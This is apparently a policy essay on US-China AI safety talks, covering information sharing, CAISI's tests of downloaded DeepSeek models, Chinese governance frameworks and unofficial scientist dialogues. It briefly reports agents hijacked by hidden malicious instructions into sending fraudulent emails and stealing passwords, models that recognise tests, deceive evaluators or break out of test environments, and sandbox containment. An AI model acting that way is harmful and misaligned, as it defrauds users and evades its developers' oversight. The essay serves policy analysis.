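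Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, proposes a more modest aim in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, published in The Korea Times. She wants each side to learn what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, without any wider bargain. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom she quotes, argues that without this knowledge each side will assume the other has sacrificed safety to win the race.

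In the race models, it can be dangerous for close rivals to know each other's capabilities. The models deal much less with rivals knowing each other's precautions, which is what Thorbecke and Sheehan want. If each country takes more care than the other believes, knowing this should ease the pressure to cut corners. But if each learns that the other is as careless as it suspected, that might make matters worse.

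Sheehan suggests technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, testing models that recognise when they are being tested, and building secure sandboxes. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He considers standards and guidelines more realistic.

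Opponents fear that even technical talks would help China catch up. This objection is stronger for some topics than for others. A better sandbox makes a model easier to contain and does little to make it more capable. A realistic set of tasks for testing whether agents behave well is riskier to share, because a developer could use the same tasks to train its agents. Officials would miss this difference if they approved "testing" as a single topic.

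The size of the American lead supports the opponents' case less than they might expect. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. If that is right, China has less to gain from a leak, although in a close race even a small leak might be decisive. The benchmark gap also doesn't translate directly into months of lead time, and it leaves out unreleased models.

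Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, but in July he objected to "overstretching the national security concept". The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that when a safety proposal also aims to preserve America's lead, Beijing is likely to weigh its effects on both safety and that lead. He cited Amodei's September essay, which proposed both slower development and a ban on chip sales to China.

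American policy has given this fear some basis. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. After the meeting, Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He may sincerely want both safety and a lead, but Chinese officials can't easily tell which of the two a proposal is meant to serve.

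Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated this in September while saying that China was willing to continue the bilateral dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since one country can warn another about an incident without settling who should write global AI rules.

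Thorbecke argues that the talks must be kept apart from the economic contest, but the governments have done the opposite. The first AI dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade talks, and China's Commerce Ministry said it would handle the follow-up through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). As a result, the dialogue is led by people with direct access to both presidents, but it is also exposed to every argument about tariffs. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, a meeting about sandboxes might be the first thing cancelled.

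### Learning from downloaded models

The United States can learn a good deal about Chinese AI without any of this sharing, because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. CAISI downloaded three of DeepSeek's models, ran them on its own machines and compared them with four American models on 19 tests. It published the results in September 2025.

The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails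 and stole passwords.

Those figures describe models from 2025, and more recent Chinese models may do better or worse. CAISI also had a stake in the comparison, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. The measurements could still be right, and anyone with the same weights can repeat at least the tests that CAISI did not keep private. The American and British institutes likewise needed no permission from Kimi K3's developer when they jointly tested the model in 2026.

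Downloaded weights allow white-box testing, which AISI and CAISI rarely seem to get from American companies. But CAISI could see only that DeepSeek's safeguards failed, not why. DeepSeek might never have tried to build stronger ones, or it might have built them and then removed them because they blocked too many harmless requests. An American official would learn much more about how the company treats safety from knowing which explanation is right than from the 94% figure, but only DeepSeek's records or staff could provide that answer.

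Testers also can't recover the full training data from the weights, and they can't test models the developer has not released. A Chinese laboratory may be using a far more capable model internally. The weights don't include any filters the developer adds to its own online service, so customers of that service may have more protection than CAISI's tests suggest.

Timing also limits what foreign testing of open models can achieve. Zhao pointed out that anyone can copy an open model on the day it appears, and the developer can't withdraw it after that. If foreign testers then find that the model can help design a weapon, they can warn people but can't get the copies back. The talks could add most by arranging an exchange of test methods or warnings before release.

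China can't examine the leading American models as closely as the United States can examine Chinese ones, because the American developers don't release the weights. But it can read the long safety reports that American companies publish with their models, and Chinese companies publish less about how they test theirs. Each side therefore has something to ask for, although neither would find it easy to trade weights for documents.

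The American position could change quickly. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting exports of China's best models. If it stopped developers from publishing their weights, American and British institutes would lose their best source of technical information about Chinese AI, and Washington might need the dialogue much more than it does now.

### Papers, test results and unofficial talks

Published documents already show that Chinese regulators worry about many of the same dangers as American developers. The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national standards committee, lists risks from models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training. The framework is only guidance, so it shows what officials think companies should do, not whether companies do it.

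Chinese researchers were publishing about 60% more papers on frontier AI safety per month in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to the same group (both figures reported by Thorbecke).

Neither figure measures how safe Chinese models are. Chinese research as a whole has grown quickly, so safety papers may not have become a larger share of it, and a count of papers doesn't distinguish important methods from minor ones. The second figure includes any developer that published results for even one model, so some of the five may have published nothing for their other models. The other five developers may test their models and keep the results private. A dialogue that got those companies to describe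 their tests, even without the scores, would provide information that isn't publicly available.

Scientists have had more continuous contact than governments. Thorbecke counts about a dozen unofficial discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. Some include only private experts ("Track 2"), while others include officials who attend in a personal capacity ("Track 1.5"). R. David Edelman, an American participant in one such dialogue on AI and national security, had been attending for seven years when he was interviewed for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

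The best-known series of talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in 2023 and has brought together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Among other things, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or deceive its developers about what it can do.

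A larger group agreed on research priorities at a conference in April 2025. The resulting Singapore Consensus came from more than 100 participants in 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. The document lists priorities and contains no unpublished results, so a rival gains almost nothing from helping write it.

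It is hard to tell whether these meetings changed anything. China's framework lists self-improvement and deception, as the red lines did earlier, and the presidents' nuclear statement came about five years after Edelman's dialogue began. Ideas from the unofficial meetings may have reached the people who wrote the framework and the statement. But regulators also read scientific papers and saw agents break out of tests in 2026, which could have led them to the same list without any dialogue.

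It is hard to tell whether private meetings influence policy, because they leave few records and their organisers have an interest in believing that they matter. Better evidence would be a distinctive phrase or procedure that appeared first in an unofficial meeting and later in a government rule, or an official's statement of where an idea came from. A joint statement that simply resembles later policy may have helped cause it, or may just have been an early expression of a view that was already spreading.

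### What the cheap exchanges taught

The public declarations revealed almost no secrets and little about either country's models. The nuclear statement may still be valuable as a commitment, because a general who wants to automate a launch decision would have to contradict the president. It is therefore unfair to judge the statement by how much information it produced.

The Singapore Consensus and the red lines gave away only a little more and were somewhat more informative. They showed that prominent scientists on both sides could describe the dangers in the same terms, but not what any laboratory was doing about those dangers. Each government could confirm the scientists' agreement without relying on the other's word.

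CAISI's tests provided the most information about particular models, and the United States gave away only what its published methods and results revealed. The tests may even have helped DeepSeek, which could read in the results that its agents were easy to hijack. I would count that as a benefit unless the fix also made the agents much more capable, because a hijacked agent might steal users' passwords, and many of those users live outside China.

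Of these arrangements, only the incident channel is designed to give the other government facts it could not get elsewhere in time. Nothing published so far shows that either side has used it. The two governments could test it with an invented incident, such as a runaway agent in a fictional bank, and measure how long it takes to get an answer from someone with the authority to act. The drill would reveal no secrets about anyone's models. If a call went unanswered for a day, as it might have in 1999, both sides would learn of the problem before a real emergency.
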